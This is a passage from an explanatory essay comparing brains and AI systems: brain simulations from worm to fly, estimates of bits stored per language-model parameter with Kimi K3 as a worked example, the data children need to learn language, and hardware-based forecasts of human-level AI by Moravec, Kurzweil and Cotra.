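Two of the human-sized simulations came closer to performing a task. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how the cerebellum model reproduced part of a reflex that makes the eyes follow a moving scene. Some of its cells varied their firing between 50 and 80 spikes per second, within the range of 20 to 100 seen in animals. The Digital Twin Brain went further, using brain activity scans from people looking at pictures and rating them emotionally. Its builders adjusted the model until its activity matched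 the scans, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. They then trained it to predict the ratings, and its predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.66.

The result is meaningful, but it is weak evidence that the model works internally like a brain. Each scan measurement averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, which means many different sets of synapses could fit the scans equally well. The builders had also tuned the model to match the scans.

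### A worm with 302 neurons

*C. elegans* is a good control case because hardware can't be what limits simulations of it. The worm is about a millimetre long and, by the usual count, has 302 neurons. In 1986, after 15 years of work, biologists published its wiring diagram, with about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Zanichelli and colleagues note that ordinary consumer hardware easily provides the memory and computing power a simulation needs. If a wiring diagram and computing power were enough, someone should have reproduced the worm's behaviour decades ago.

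The diagram leaves out several things that a simulation needs:

- **Synaptic strengths.** Electron microscope images show where two neurons meet, but they give only indirect evidence of how strongly one affects the other. Connections also vary, and up to 40% or 50% of them can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.
- **Neuron dynamics.** Many of the worm's neurons don't fire spikes and instead send signals that vary smoothly in strength. To model such a cell, researchers need to know how its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through, respond to voltage. They have recorded this directly in only a few cells, so they often borrow values from other species.
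- **Chemical signalling.** The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can spread beyond the synapses. Researchers have matched these with receptors in 461 pairings. No simulation in the survey includes them.

In an experiment described in the survey, Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how others responded, across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the wiring diagram would predict, partly because neurons also signal outside the synapses.

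OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can simulate basic crawling. In its model, signals pass from the neurons to the body but not back. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, also sends information from the body back to the neurons. It has 136 detailed neurons and a body with 96 muscles, and it moves towards a chemical source in a realistic zigzag. Its builders checked five neurons against direct electrical recordings and assigned values to the others by grouping them with similar cells. They set the synapses by searching for values that reproduced recorded brain activity. BAAIWorm is an advance, but it covers less than half of the worm's neurons and only one of its behaviours. Real worms also learn which smells signal food, search in different ways when food runs out, and sleep.

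Another approach is to train an artificial neural network to predict the worm's brain activity from past recordings, without modelling the biology. With data from 284 worms, Simeon and colleagues could predict about 20 seconds ahead at most. Errors fell steadily with more data, and the survey calculates from this that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. That is a large but conceivable project, which suggests that part of the problem is a lack of effort. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

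### The fruit fly's wiring diagram

Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. Its brain has about 140,000 neurons, and researchers completed a wiring diagram of an adult's brain in 2024. Shiu and colleagues used the diagram to simulate more than 127,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They estimated from earlier work whether each neuron excites or inhibits its targets, and used the number of synapses between two neurons as the strength of their connection. They fitted only one number, a scale factor for all synapses, choosing it so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would drive a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts.

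The model's predictions about feeding and grooming matched 91% of 164 experimental results, including tests in which researchers silenced or activated particular neurons in living flies. Shiu and Arkhipov both co-wrote the survey that reports this figure. The result is good evidence that the wiring alone determines much of what happens in some circuits, but the test covered two well-studied circuits that respond fairly directly to a stimulus. The model also cannot learn, and its neurons are silent until someone activates them, whereas a living brain is always active.

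Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system, with connections based on its anatomy. They didn't know the strength of each type of synapse or how quickly each type of neuron responds, so they set these values by training the network to detect motion in film clips. The trained network reproduced several known properties of real fly neurons, such as which cells respond to which direction of movement. The model did much worse when the researchers altered the wiring or changed which synapses excite and which inhibit.

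### Getting the data for larger brains

A wiring diagram of a mammal's brain would cost far more. The largest detailed reconstruction from a mouse covers one cubic millimetre of cortex, with 523 million synapses. Software traces the neurons through the images, but people have to correct its mistakes, and they have fully checked only about 2% of the neurons in that sample. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of $1 billion or more for checking a whole mouse brain. Software is improving quickly, and one recent system reportedly makes checking 84 times faster. But a human brain has roughly 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's. In the human sample whose images took up 1.4 petabytes, researchers had fully checked 104 of about 16,000 cells.

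Recording the activity of every neuron is harder still. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can follow single cells only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Electrodes can record from a few thousand cells at most. According to the survey, complete recordings of a mammal's brain are infeasible for the foreseeable future. The survey recommends learning how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules in worms, fish and flies, then applying this to larger brains.

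Researchers could also estimate the missing values by fitting a simulation to existing recordings, as the builders of the Digital Twin Brain did. But *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of brain models, warns that detailed spiking simulations are hard to fit. Each new set of values requires rerunning the whole simulation, and there are a great many values to try. Faster hardware helps with this search, but it can't make up for recordings too coarse to distinguish one set of values from another.

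### Copying a brain and training a network

AI doesn't need to copy a brain. Language models write and translate without simulating biological neurons. Even one of the most capable simulated fruit flies doesn't use the real fly's wiring. Vaxenburg and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to control its body, using recordings of real flies and trial and error. The simulated fly can walk, fly and make sharp turns in the air.

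This reply is correct, and it limits what we can conclude about AI from the brain simulations. They are strong evidence that a machine can have a brain's capacity without coming close to its abilities. LineShine has enough memory and speed to run a network with as many neurons as a brain, but the network can't do anything that a person would recognise as thinking. However, the network, like the disk of coin tosses, has no way to learn, so the simulations are only weak evidence against the view that AI progress comes mainly from scale.

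Copying a brain and training a neural network both require finding useful values for an enormous number of connections. Researchers copying a brain have to measure those values or infer them from recordings, and a faster computer can't provide the measurements. When they train a network, they can start with random values and use computing power directly to improve them through a learning procedure. More hardware has therefore been much more useful for building AI than for copying brains.

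If a brain simulation were given a learning rule, its speed would become a serious problem. At the Digital Twin Brain's best speed, 65 times slower than a brain, simulating the first 20 years of a person's life would take 1,300 years.

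## What a language model stores, and how much text it needs

The closest thing an AI system has to a person's memory is the parameters of one trained model, not the data centre that runs it. Experiments on small models suggest that the largest open-weight model of 2026 (one whose parameters anyone can download) could store about 0.7 terabytes of facts. That is well over 100 times what a person could take in over a century, but well under 1% of the estimated capacity of a brain's synapses. Models of this kind train on roughly 100,000 times as much language as a child hears.

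### How a fact gets into the parameters

Suppose the training text says that Anya Forger was born on October 2, 1996. At first the model gives "October" no higher probability after "born on" than any other month. Each time the fact appears in training, "October" becomes slightly more likely after her name. After enough repetitions the model produces the right date almost every time, although no single parameter contains it.

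Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Attention layers carry information between words, for example from the name to the words "born on". Feed-forward layers then process each position separately. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes research showing that feed-forward layers work like a memory with keys and values. Some parameters respond to a pattern, such as this name in a sentence about birth, and others then make the matching answer more likely. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI, reports that researchers have tested such explanations by blocking individual layers while a model retrieves a fact.

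Attention layers can also store facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, removed the feed-forward layers before training and found that, with enough repetition, the attention layers could store just as much per parameter. In models near their storage capacity, removing only the last layer could destroy far more than that layer's share of the knowledge. Facts therefore seem to be spread across layers, and retrieving one may require several of them.

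### Two measurements of bits per parameter

Nobody knows how many bits of knowledge ordinary text contains, so both of the main measurements used artificial data. Allen-Zhu and Li invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun. There are about 2 × 10^14 combinations, so one person's details take 47.6 bits. They turned these details into short biographies, with 50 possible wordings for each fact, and used the biographies to train models of 1 million to 500 million parameters.

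They then calculated the stored bits from the model's loss on only the words that stated the facts. If there are 300 possible universities, a model that gives the right one a probability of 1/300 has stored no bits about it, and one that gives it a probability of 1 has stored log2(300), or about 8.2 bits. They added up the bits for all the facts, included the information about which names were in the dataset, and divided the total by the number of parameters to get bits per parameter.

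When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 appearances, the figure fell to about 1 bit. The shape of the network made little difference. After training on questions and answers about half of the people, the models could also use the stored facts to answer questions about the other half.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured storage capacity by training models on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 pieces, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities, so a piece takes 11 bits to store and a sequence takes 704. A model can predict such data better than chance only by memorising it. The researchers trained each model on larger and larger datasets until the total amount it memorised stopped rising. A model with 6.9 million parameters levelled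 off at about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 sequences. Overall, they estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

### Why the figures differ

Morris and colleagues counted every bit the model memorised, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts, although their models also had to learn the English sentences around them. A model also has to recall a fact from a name, however the prompt is worded, whereas it only has to continue a random sequence from the beginning of that sequence.

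Repetition also differed. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps of 2,048 sequences, so a model learning 36,000 sequences trained on each one about 57,000 times. But this is probably not the main reason for the gap. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) repeated facts up to 40,000 times and still got only 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their larger datasets. They used random facts made of a subject, relation and object, like "Paris, capital of, France", and looked for the smallest model that could learn them all perfectly.

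Their headline result is that the number of facts a model can memorise grows exponentially with its width (the length of the list of numbers it uses for each word). But the model's parameter count also grows with the dataset, because each new subject in their experiment gets its own row in a table of parameters. In the largest test, the model had to store about 700,000 bits, with roughly 316,000 parameters in the table and 4,617 elsewhere. Counting every parameter gives 2.2 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's result. Leaving out the table would imply about 150 bits for each remaining parameter, several times more than a parameter physically contains.

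Other data can give a lower figure. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a method based on that of Morris and colleagues to random labels and got about 0.8 bits per parameter. No single figure applies to all data, but 2 bits per parameter is reasonable for facts that appear many times in a model's training data.

These experiments used models thousands of times smaller than the largest ones. Li instead tested 93 open-weight models, with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, on facts ranging from famous to very obscure. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, and size explained 91% of the variation. Newer models were no more accurate than older ones of the same size, even though small models have improved rapidly at reasoning. Li's explanation is that better methods can compress a skill, but a fact that can't be inferred from others, such as a founding year, has to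 take up space in the model.

This is good evidence that model size matters for factual knowledge, but 91% probably overstates the relationship. Li dropped questions that a less capable reference model got right and a more capable one got wrong, which favours larger models. How often a fact appears in the training text matters too. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that recall depends on both model size and how common the topic is.

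### Why file size overstates knowledge

A model's file size is its number of parameters multiplied by the number of bits used to store each one. Developers can change the number of bits with little effect on what the model knows, because most of the extra precision doesn't store knowledge. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision from 16 to 32 bits, the file size doubled, but capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li reduced trained models from 16 bits to 8 with almost no loss of knowledge.

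Reducing precision too far lowers a model's capacity. When Allen-Zhu and Li cut their models to 4 bits, capacity fell to 0.7 bits per parameter. They suggested that developers could avoid some of this loss by training at the lower precision, so that the model can adapt to it.

### A worked example with Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which has 2.78 trillion parameters. Moonshot called it the world's largest open-weight system, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026). The blog post *2.8 Trillion Parameters And No Partnership Label* (Hermes, 2026) says that K3's November successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, also has about 2.8 trillion.

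K3's parameters would take up 5.56 terabytes at 16 bits each, according to 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026) gives the actual download size as 1.56 terabytes, which is about 4.5 bits per parameter. Moonshot stored most of the parameters at 4 bits and used that precision in the later stages of training. A group called QuantTrio has since released *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, which cuts most of the parameters to 2.5 bits without changing how many there are.

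K3 uses only 104 billion parameters for each piece of text. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so its layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and it chooses a few for each piece. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* lists 896 experts, of which the model selects 16. The total number of parameters is still the better guide to how much a model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a model with 32 experts that used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, and an ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter. Li also found that the total number of parameters predicted a model's knowledge better than the number it used at a time.

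At 2 bits per parameter, K3 could store 5.6 × 10^12 bits, or 0.70 terabytes. The table compares this with the brain estimates from earlier sections.

| What the figure measures | Terabytes |
|---|---|
| Brain: synapse strengths, extrapolated from rats | 110 to 190 |
| Brain: retrieval in simplified attractor networks | 3 to 80 |
| K3: file at 16 bits per parameter | 5.56 |
| K3: file as published | 1.56 |
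| K3: capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | 1.25 |
| K3: capacity at 2 bits per parameter | 0.70 |
| K3: capacity at 1 bit per parameter, for rarer facts | 0.35 |
| Person: most that could enter in 100 years | 0.004 |
| Person: Landauer's estimate from memory tests | 0.000125 |

The file size is best compared with the synapse estimate, because both count the physical states available for storage. On that estimate, a brain has about 70 to 120 times the capacity of K3's published file. The 2-bit figure is closer to a memory test, because it counts what people can retrieve by prompting the model. By that figure, K3 could store about 170 times as much as a person could take in over a century.

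K3 could store much less factual knowledge than its 0.7-terabyte capacity allows. The amount depends partly on how often the training text repeated each fact, which nobody outside Moonshot can calculate because the company hasn't disclosed the text's size. Useless text can also greatly reduce how much a model stores. When seven eighths of Allen-Zhu and Li's training data consisted of random facts about other people, most of which appeared at most once, the capacity for useful facts repeated 100 times fell 20-fold. Marking the useful biographies with a special symbol reduced the loss to a factor of two.

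Even a small part of that would still be a lot of knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. K3 could hold about 400 times as much.

### Is a parameter a synapse?

When Moonshot released K3, a representative told Chinese state television that parameters are like the neural connections in a human brain (央视财经, *2.8万亿，全球最大的开源模型来了*, 2026). The comparison is partly reasonable, since both are connection strengths that change with learning. They also hold a similar number of bits, about 2 to 4 for a parameter and 4 to 5 for a rat synapse, though the first figure is based on what a model can recall and the second on the synapse's physical size.

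If one parameter counts as one synapse, K3 is between 1/115 and 1/65 the size of a human brain. But a parameter and a synapse don't contribute equally to computation. A transformer applies the same parameters at every position in a text, whereas a synapse connects two particular neurons and can't be reused elsewhere. The brain would therefore need many copies of a circuit to do what a transformer does by running one set of parameters repeatedly. On the other hand, a synapse's effect depends on timing, unlike a parameter's. Synapses also keep changing throughout life, while K3's parameters stay fixed when people use it.

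These differences bias the count in both directions, so no single conversion factor can correct it. The count is also a poor guide to capability. K3 has about 100 times as many parameters as the simulated mouse cortex has synapses, and about 1% as many as a human brain has synapses. Neither ratio suggests that K3 would be able to write software but not walk.

### Looking things up

A model doesn't have to store every fact it uses. A program can search the web or a database and add the results to the text the model is working on. K3 can take in about a million tokens at once, or roughly 750,000 words. Li cites research in which models were unreliable on obscure facts when they relied on their parameters but succeeded when they could look the facts up.

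The number of facts stored in a model's parameters matters much less when the model can look things up, because an ordinary disk can hold more text than any person could read. The model still needs enough stored knowledge to choose a search, understand the result and notice when the result is wrong, as does a person with a phone. A fair comparison therefore gives web access to both or to neither. With access, storage hardly limits either one.

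### How much text a child needs

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes 10 million to 100 million words as a developmentally realistic amount of language. The upper figure equals about 20,000 words a day for 13 years. Morris and colleagues note that one model with 8 billion parameters was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the pieces into which a model divides text. That is around 11 trillion words, or 110,000 times the upper figure. A person hearing 20,000 words a day would need about 1.5 million years to hear that many.

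Some of this gap exists because models learn much more than children do. At one bit per character, 100 million words contain about 75 megabytes of information. No learner, however efficient, could get 0.7 terabytes of facts from that. A model meant to know chemistry, law and a dozen programming languages needs text about all of them.

But models also seem to need far more repetition than people do. Allen-Zhu and Li's models took hundreds of repetitions to fill their capacity, while a person can often remember a fact after hearing it once or twice. The comparison isn't exact, since the models were learning millions of facts at once and had little spare capacity.

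### The BabyLM challenge

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from a child-sized amount of text. Entrants train a model on fewer than 10 million words in one main track and fewer than 100 million in the other. Many of the tests are about grammar, and some check whether the model gives a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a nearly identical one with a mistake.

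The organisers found that the best entries in the first round outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Those entries used a different architecture and training method, and their results show that a model can do well on these tests without the usual amount of text. However, a program can go over the same text many times, so limiting it to the number of words a child encounters doesn't limit the amount of training. In the 2024 round, entries that used more training compute tended to score higher under the same word limit, so computing power can make up for some missing text.

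The fourth round, in 2026, added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). A separate Chinese competition, *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), took place that year.

Good grammar scores do not show that 100 million words are enough for everything a language model does. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that grammar is a tiny fraction of what an adult knows about English, so the challenge mostly tests the part of language that takes the least storage. The training text also isn't quite what a child hears. Only 39% of the first round's text was developmentally plausible, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), and the rest included sources such as Wikipedia.

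### Senses and evolution

A common reply is that children learn from much more than words. They see what people are talking about, handle objects and get responses when they speak. Zheng and Meister's figures imply that the senses deliver about a billion bits per second. By the age of four, a child who is awake for 12 hours a day would have received nearly 8 petabytes of raw data, more than 100 times the roughly 60 terabytes in 15 trillion tokens of text.

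Most of that data is repetitive, though, and vision can't be essential, because children born blind also learn to speak. Adding pictures has not helped much so far in the BabyLM challenge, where no 2024 entry in the track combining images and text beat the organisers' baseline models. This is only weak evidence against the reply, since looking at captioned pictures is very different from playing with a parent who responds.

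Another reply is that a child inherits, through evolution, part of what a model has to learn. A newborn's brain has an organised structure, while a model's parameters start out random. The starting point matters most when there is little text to learn from. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that built-in biases dominate a model trained on only as much text as a child receives. These biases come from the model's architecture, starting values and training procedure. A child's starting point presumably matters for the same reason.

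The genome is too small to replace the training text. It holds at most 0.8 gigabytes, about 1/2,000 the size of K3's published file, and most of that has nothing to do with language. Evolution can't have given us many facts about the world this way, but it could have given us a better way to learn. A few megabytes of instructions about how neurons connect and when synapses change might let a person learn from far less experience.

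### Whether capacity explains the gap

Some evidence supports the argument that the brain learns from less text because it has more capacity. Basareh and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models memorised their training text faster. But by the one-to-one count, a brain is only about 100 times larger than K3, and this would have to account for a roughly 100,000-fold difference in text. K3's greater size also doesn't explain why the small BabyLM entries beat much larger models on grammar.

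Extra storage can make it easier for a model to memorise text instead of learning general rules. When Morris and colleagues trained models on small datasets of real text, the models memorised individual passages. They began to do better on new text only when the dataset exceeded their capacity, perhaps because they then had to use patterns that many passages shared to save space. By Morris and colleagues' estimate, the model with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes. Its training text contains about 7.5 terabytes at one bit per character, so the model can memorise only a tiny part of it.

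A child is in the opposite position, with more than 100 terabytes of synaptic capacity and about 75 megabytes of language. The brain has room to store every sentence more than a million times over, yet children learn rules and apply them to words they have never heard. Some artificial networks also generalise when they have spare capacity, so generalising this way doesn't require anything unique to brains. The child's advantage must come largely from how the brain learns and what it starts with, because unused storage can't explain it.

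## Forecasts that dated human-level AI by brain-equivalent hardware

Some of the best-known forecasts of human-level AI are based on estimates of how much computing a brain does and when machines will be able to do as much. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the brain's running speed and the falling price of computers. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the much larger amount of computing needed to train a machine. Kurzweil's date of 2029 looks plausible in late 2026, although the cheap hardware he based it on is late and AI did not develop as he expected. Cotra was largely right about how companies would build AI, but her median date of about 2050 now looks roughly 20 years too late.

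### Moravec and the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI programs improve at about the same pace as the computers available to AI researchers. To estimate the speed they would need to match a person, he started with the retina. Scientists understand it better than most of the brain, and robot vision programs do similar work. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes:

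1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so scaling the retina estimate by volume gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain, a tenth of Carlsmith's central estimate.

The weakest step is scaling up by volume, which assumes that every part of the brain computes as much per cubic centimetre as the retina does. Scaling by neurons gives a very different answer. Moravec counts 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, a ratio of 1,000, so a computer would need only 10^12 instructions per second to match the brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that his estimate from the 1980s did use neuron counts and came to 10^13.

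Moravec checked the 1998 figure against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second to do the same, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and concluded that the match supported the estimate. But he had no independent reason to choose a thirtieth rather than a third or a thousandth. Better software has also undermined the comparison. In 2009 the program Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires at grandmaster level. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, 10,000 times fewer than Deep Blue.

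### When Moravec's hardware arrived

Moravec expected supercomputers to reach 10^14 within about ten years, but thought nobody would spend tens of millions of dollars on a machine to do what any person can do. Humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. He predicted from the trend in prices that home computers would be fast enough before 2030.

Cheap machines reached roughly the speed Moravec named at roughly the time he predicted. Nvidia's RTX 3080, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in 2020 for $699, with a peak speed of about 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 16 bits, or 3 × 10^13 at 32 bits. A FLOP isn't quite the same as one of Moravec's instructions, so the comparison is approximate. IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had already passed 10^14 FLOP/s on Linpack in 2005, when no AI program could hold a conversation.

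Moravec was wrong about memory. He observed that computers tended to have about one byte of memory for every instruction per second, and that a brain would have the same ratio if each of its 10^14 synapses held one byte. By that rule, the RTX 3080 should have 100 terabytes, but it has 10 gigabytes, a ten-thousandth as much.

The best AI of 2020 didn't come from home computers either. Training the language model GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP, and a machine running at Moravec's 10^14 operations per second would need around 30 years to do that. Moravec partly foresaw this. He wrote that factories might train robots on supercomputers 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own computers, then copy the results into each robot. A machine 1,000 times as fast as Moravec's figure could do GPT-3's training in 12 days. Few people in 1998 described the split between training and use so clearly, but companies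 now train AI with far more than 1,000 times a home computer's power.

Moravec's explanation for the slow start of AI is harder to judge, because computing power, data and learning methods all improved together and the history can't show how much each contributed. He argued that from 1960 to 1990 the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about a million instructions per second, because research groups bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. After 1990 it doubled every year, and programs began to read text and recognise speech. This timing is consistent with hardware determining the rate of progress, but by his own account the successful programs also learned from examples instead of following hand-written rules, and one speech recogniser trained on hundreds of hours of recordings.

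Moravec expected brain-equivalent hardware in the 2020s, and people sometimes mistake this for his date for human-level AI. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected machines with that much computing power to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. His 1998 article compared progress to a flood that had covered arithmetic decades earlier, had reached chess and theorem proving, and would cover movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction last. As of late 2026, AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, while robots still can't match people at ordinary physical work, as he expected. However, AI learned to hold a conversation long before it could do housework, and he had put both kinds of skill among the last that AI would master.

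### Kurzweil and the price of computing

Kurzweil's estimate for the brain was about 100 times higher. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he put it at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power about 20 years later. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) gives his target year as 2023. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil used 10^16 for matching what the brain does and 10^19 for copying a particular person's brain.

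The book also predicts that by 2029 a machine will pass the Turing test by convincing human judges in conversation that it is a person. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument for the book's more famous date, 2045, when Kurzweil expected machine intelligence to transform society. The argument combines a projected price of computing with a guess about how much machine computation such a change would take. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* objects that Kurzweil seems to have cherry-picked the technologies in his many charts of exponential growth.

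Supercomputers reached 10^16 FLOP/s in 2011, when Japan's K computer passed that speed on Linpack. Cheap hardware is taking longer than forecast. Nvidia's RTX 5090, released in 2025 at $1,999, has a 16-bit peak of about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. That is about 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s per $1,000, or one-fiftieth of Kurzweil's lower figure for the brain.

Kurzweil's date for AI has held up better than his date for the hardware. O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, quotes him as having "consistently said 2029", which for years was far earlier than most researchers expected. Language models have already passed short versions of the Turing test. They also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though they can't yet do everything a person can. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date even though a brain's worth of computing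 still costs far more than $1,000. The likely reason is that companies spent billions of dollars on data centres instead of waiting for cheap machines.

Kurzweil was also mostly wrong about the software. He told Edge that the software was more controversial than the hardware, and that people would design it "largely by understanding how the brain works". He correctly expected computers to become massively parallel, and neural networks take some inspiration from the brain. But developers trained language models on text without reverse-engineering a brain, and researchers have not yet reverse-engineered even a worm's brain.

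### Cotra's biological anchors

*Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) tries to estimate when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, which Cotra pictured as a model able to do almost any job that a person can do remotely. The report avoids the main mistake in comparing running speeds, which is to ignore the computing needed to produce a capable system. Cotra published it for discussion and warned that it might contain errors.

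Nobody knew how much training compute that would take, so Cotra used several biological quantities, which she called anchors:

- **Lifetime.** A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for about 30 years performs 10^24 FLOP in total. Cotra allowed for machines learning much less efficiently than children, and raised the median for 2020 to about 10^28.
- **Neural networks.** A network that does about as much computing per second as a brain learns by the methods of 2020. The total depends on how much data it needs and how long each example takes.
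- **Genome.** The network has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, but each example takes a long time.
- **Evolution.** Training repeats all the computing done by the nervous systems of our ancestors, which comes to more than 10^40 FLOP.

According to Epoch AI, she spread 90% of her probability over these anchors and assigned the other 10% to the possibility that they were all far too low.

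Most of the weight was on the neural network anchors, which depend on what Cotra called the effective horizon length. This is how long a model has to work before it can find out whether it did well. When a model predicts the next word, it finds out almost at once. If it is learning to run a long project, it might have to wait weeks. Roughly, the calculation is:

training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

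Yudkowsky's critique gives round figures of 10^16 FLOP per second and 10^13 training examples. Training would take 10^29 FLOP, a million times GPT-3's total, if each example lasted one second, and 10^33 FLOP if each lasted about three hours.

Cotra then estimated how soon this amount would become affordable. She projected that spending on training would grow and that FLOP per dollar would double every two and a half years. She also adjusted for better algorithms, which reduce the computing needed for the same result.

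*Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review, reports that the model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra put the median at about 2050.

### How the date went wrong

Cotra based her adjustment for algorithms mainly on a study of image recognition. It found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet, a leading network from 2012, with 44 times less training compute, which meant the compute required had halved every 16 months. Cotra thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower, because researchers can't directly test improvements on a system that doesn't exist yet. She therefore assumed a halving every two to three years. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

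*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, identifies this as the most important error. It draws on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who checked the model's assumptions against Epoch AI's data:

| Growth per year | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used for training | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
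| Both combined | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale, and faster growth in computing power accounts for the rest. Even the unadjusted image-recognition result, about 1.7 times a year, would have been much too low. Alexander's explanation is that AlexNet's level was an easy target on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements, while frontier models had more room to improve.

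These errors compound, so six years of growth at the actual rate multiply effective compute, which counts both hardware and algorithms, by about 1.5 million, an increase that would have taken 11 years at the model's rate. Starting from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP, the largest training runs of 2026 would be equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with the algorithms of 2020. That is more than Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor and roughly equal to the result of the neural network calculation with one-second examples, but 10,000 times less than the result with three-hour examples.

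When Crox put the newer growth rates into a later model by Tom Davidson, which also includes AI speeding up AI research, the date for human-level AI moved from the early 2040s to 2030. In the same exercise, *Takeoff speeds update* also lowered the amount of compute needed, because AI systems could already automate an estimated 1% to 10% of AI research tasks. So Alexander's account, in which one wrong parameter explains most of the error, is probably a little too simple.

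### Cotra's later revisions

In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI earlier, to about 2040, and raised the probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her main reason was that a less capable AI than she had assumed would be enough. An AI that automated most AI research could quickly lead to one that did everything else, and it might not need training on very long tasks. Her earlier forecast had also started from a price of computing that was nearly ten times too high.

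In February 2026 Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI would "probably in the early 2030s" do any remote task better than the best human experts. Soon afterwards, she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Cotra, 2026) that some of her January forecasts already looked too cautious. They concerned the length of software tasks that AI can complete about half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR, the research organisation where she now works, produces these estimates. Cotra had predicted about 24 hours by the end of 2026. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. She now expected more than 100 hours by December, and put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2026 at about 10%.

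Nearly all of Cotra's revisions have brought the date closer, and they had little to do with biology. Her 2022 revision came from thinking about which tasks mattered, and her 2026 revisions came from watching what AI could do. Other forecasters have moved the same way. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, explained in 2026 that it had used METR's task lengths, rather than the brain, to estimate the compute needed for an AI that could replace human programmers. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

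### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky argues that none of these biological quantities constrains how people will build AI. He says the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about making AI, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of that knowledge. Forecasters can plot available computing power, but they don't know the other two. He thinks they use measurements of the brain because those can be obtained, even though they don't provide the number forecasters need.

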